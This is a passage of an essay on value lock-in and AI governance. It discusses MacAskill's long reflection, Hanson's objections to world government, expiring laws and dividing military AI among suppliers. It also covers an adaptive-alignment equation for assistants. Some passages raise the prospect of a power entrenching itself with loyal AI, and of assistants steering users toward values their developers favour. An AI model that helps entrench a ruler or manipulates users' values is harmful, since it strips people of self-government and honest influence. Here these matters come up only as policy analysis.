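France once had a protection of this kind, the Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV issued in 1598 and declared perpetual and irrevocable. It let Protestants hold public office and worship in certain places, and Henry also let them garrison dozens of fortified towns. Louis XIII took away their fortresses in 1629 after defeating them in war, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Declaring it irrevocable did little to protect the Protestants once they could no longer defend themselves.

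An AI built to enforce the edict might have saved them. But the edict also kept Catholicism as the state religion and made Protestants pay tithes to the Catholic Church, and the AI would have enforced those terms forever too. The edict was generous for its time, yet few people today would want to live under it. Anyone who makes a protection permanent should make as little else permanent as possible.

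### Poor ways to improve

People can want values to keep changing without wanting the old causes of change back. Death, copying mistakes and conquest have sometimes made room for better values, but none of them favours values because they are better.

Ancient China shows that conquest can help worse values replace better ones. MacAskill's example of a plastic culture is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence. Schliesser points out that it is also known as the Warring States period, and thinks the absence of an empire helped so many views to flourish. The Mohists taught equal concern for everyone and condemned wars of aggression. The state of Qin, which had organised itself on Legalist lines for farming and war, conquered its last rival in 221 BC. According to the traditional account, it ordered the burning of other schools'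 books eight years later. Qin's dynasty collapsed within 15 years of its victory, but the Mohists never recovered.

Qin won because it had the best army, so its victory doesn't show whether the Mohists were wrong. Similarly, a child who misunderstands a parent's values may end up with better or worse ones, and a death removes good views along with bad. At times, these events did end the control of people who wouldn't listen, but elections and term limits can do that without killing anyone.

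Variety in values doesn't require war either. Schliesser mentions Max Weber, who traced competing values to the division of labour, and Plato, who traced them to the many kinds of people who flourish in a democracy. He criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to the institutions that sustain this variety.

### Closed to force, open to argument

Much of this disagreement disappears if we specify what a society should be stable against. A society could prevent force and accident from changing its values while still letting votes and moral reflection change them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, allows for this exception.

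Suppose AI systems run a country's army and police. They obey whichever government wins a free election, refuse to help with a coup, and accept new basic instructions only after a referendum. No assassin, general or software fault could change the country's values, but its citizens could still decide that they had been wrong about punishment or the treatment of animals, and change the law.

Germany's 1949 constitution lets parliament amend most of it with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but no amendment may affect the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Its drafters remembered 1933, when the Reichstag voted by more than two-thirds to let Hitler's government make laws without it. By then the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers had surrounded the building.

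Someone has to decide whether a vote like that one was free and which of the arguments before it were manipulation. AI makes this harder because chatbots can change people's moral judgements in a single conversation. People still disagree about whether a majority should ever be able to vote away a minority's rights, even after an honest debate.

MacAskill argues that society needs to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox" (quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). A reviewer in Prospect calls the things worth protecting "meta-values", such as the habits of exploring moral questions and letting opinions compete. MacAskill would rather remove the risk of lock-in entirely. But in a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for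 open-minded, exploratory values.

MacAskill would apply the same idea to AI systems. A system with slightly wrong moral views would probably try to keep them, but one with a slightly wrong way of thinking about morality might correct itself, so a developer can be less exact about the way of thinking than about the views. He doubts that companies will build systems that revise their own morals, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. Such systems would also be harder to control.

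### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord's best-known proposal is the long reflection. Humanity would first make extinction and other permanent disasters very unlikely. It would then put off irreversible steps, such as locking in its values or settling other star systems, while people debated what kind of future they wanted. Suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for any intermediate state that puts society on track for a nearly ideal future. Such a society might be rich, safe and good at avoiding war. It would keep many futures possible, organize debate so that better arguments tended to win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more cautious, arguing that people should make a long effort to fix their own flaws before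 they build extremely powerful technology, because they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and too unaware of it.

A long pause could also make people think worse. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, war and commerce punish people who misunderstand the world, whereas in a sheltered debate an idea can spread because it is fun to believe or makes its supporters look good. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and many would use moral arguments to demand a larger share. According to the post, MacAskill's proposal may not forbid growth, though a ban on settling space would eventually limit it.

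Hanson objected to the whole idea in 2021, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argues that small choices by many people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be very expensive to reverse. American cities, for example, came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. In Hanson's view, this would amount to a world government.

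The reflection might then never end. People would get used to a static world, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision. Suppose 20 blocs must all agree, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready when the question comes up. The chance that all 20 agree is about 12 per cent, and if one of them is opposed on principle, the reflection never ends.

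Ord prefers a narrower version, with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. A ban on sending settlers to other stars could be one such rule, since a launch would be hard to hide. But parents who quietly chose their children's political preferences would be much harder to stop without the kind of surveillance Hanson fears.

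### Whether a protector would become a ruler

Hanson's objection also applies to limits on competition between countries. A central power strong enough to protect reflection, or to hold back the largest nations, could also impose its own values. He thinks many people want such a power because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson grants that global government could suppress war. But without outside competitors, it would be freer to silence dissent and entrench itself, and if it failed, it would fail everywhere at once. He also suspects it might decay, as large software systems, old legal codes and empires tend to. Decay would at least make permanent rule less likely, though the rest of civilisation might collapse with the government.

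MacAskill answers that leaving competition alone would also lock in values, because the ideologies that produced the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would eventually suppress all the others, much as Qin did. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how such dominance could last, since a winner with loyal AI might avoid the collapse that ended Qin after 15 years.

Both dangers are real, and which is worse depends on whether rivalry would last without regulation. A shared authority would add a new danger if several powers would otherwise keep checking one another for centuries, but without one, a power that is about to win anyway would be left unrestrained. It is hard to tell which case we are in, because four or five developers are still closely matched but most of them answer to one government. That uncertainty favours measures that would help in either case and don't need a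 new central power.

### Laws that expire

One such measure is to give important new laws and institutions an end date. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that a law lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, on the grounds that the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a set amount of computation. If AI systems were thinking 100 times as fast as people, they would do 2,000 years' worth of thinking in 20 calendar years.

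An expiry date reverses the default that worries Hanson. If continuing the long reflection required the agreement of the same 20 blocs, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of being renewed at each review, and no small group could keep it going.

Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Countries set up Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. Five years later they began negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years after that. MacAskill says the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks the approach would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

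But expiry dates also threaten good laws. Under Jefferson's rule, the US constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 would have lapsed in 1884. By then the federal government had largely stopped protecting black Southerners, and the amendment's supporters might have lost the vote to renew it. So expiry dates suit new and uncertain arrangements better than basic rights.

This proposal avoids Hanson's objection because countries can put end dates in their own laws and in treaties with each other. It works only if the people and machines that enforce a law or treaty stop when it expires. An AI built to uphold a treaty forever would have to treat the expiry date as part of the treaty.

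### Spreading power and trying things out

*How to Make the Future Better* also lists ways to keep power divided. A government could buy its military AI from several companies, have more than one branch oversee it, and require it to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Countries that make essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, could strengthen their position to gain bargaining power over whoever led in AI. Hanson's objection doesn't apply to these measures either, since they increase the number of groups that can say no.

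MacAskill's earlier idea of limiting how populous any country may become has the same problem, because someone would have to enforce the limit against the largest countries. It also conflicts with his proposal that societies experiment with different ways of living and allow fairly free migration, since where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* notes that a population limit might force the United States to turn migrants away, which would destroy that evidence. MacAskill compares the limit to antitrust law, but the post replies that American and European law forbids unfair ways of becoming a monopoly, not being one. A closer parallel would ban conquest and let countries grow by attracting people.

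Migration is an imperfect test. A society that raised few children and relied on its neighbours for workers might be a pleasant place to live, but it couldn't exist without those neighbours. Experiments are still useful, and Hanson supports more of them. Any country can try one without asking a world authority, as long as nobody is strong enough to forbid it.

MacAskill also gives an argument against dividing power. Suppose a good future requires getting five separate issues right, and a different group decides each one with a 60 per cent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is about 8 per cent. A single ruler who was equally likely to be right on everything or wrong on everything would have a 50 per cent chance. MacAskill warns against acting on this, because people who seek power should doubt that they would use it as nobly as they expect, and because it is better to keep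 many moral views in contention where good arguments can persuade people. The example also depends on the ruler being either right on all five issues or wrong on all five, and a ruler who was wrong on everything might never have to give up power.

### Assistants that let go

AI assistants may also hold people to their old values, on a smaller scale and without any government involvement. Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which an assistant's influence weakens while its user is adjusting to new conditions and returns once the user has adjusted.

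Their rule for the strength of that influence, α, is:

dα/dt = −ηαd² + κ(α* − α)

Here d is the distance between the user's values and the values that would serve them best in present conditions, and α* is the normal strength of the influence. η sets how fast a gap weakens the influence, and κ sets how fast the influence recovers. If d stayed constant, the influence's strength, α, would settle at κα*/(κ + ηd²). For example, if α* were 0.8 and the gap were large enough that ηd² was three times κ, α would fall to 0.2.

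In a simulated shock, an assistant whose influence was fixed at a strength of 0.8 held its user to outdated values, while an adaptive one weakened its influence and let the user move on. But the adaptive assistant's picture of the user had stayed near the old values, so when its influence recovered, it pulled the user back. Making the assistant learn faster during the shock largely solved this. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments could make real systems swing back and forth.

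Such a scheme wouldn't need a world government, but a version of Hanson's objection still applies. Calculating d requires knowing which values would serve the user best, and nobody can measure that for moral questions. The developer would have to decide, and could then loosen the assistant's hold whenever users were moving towards values the company liked. A simpler assistant could instead learn faster whenever its user's own views began to change. It would sometimes follow a passing mood, but nobody would have to tell it which values the user ought to end up with.
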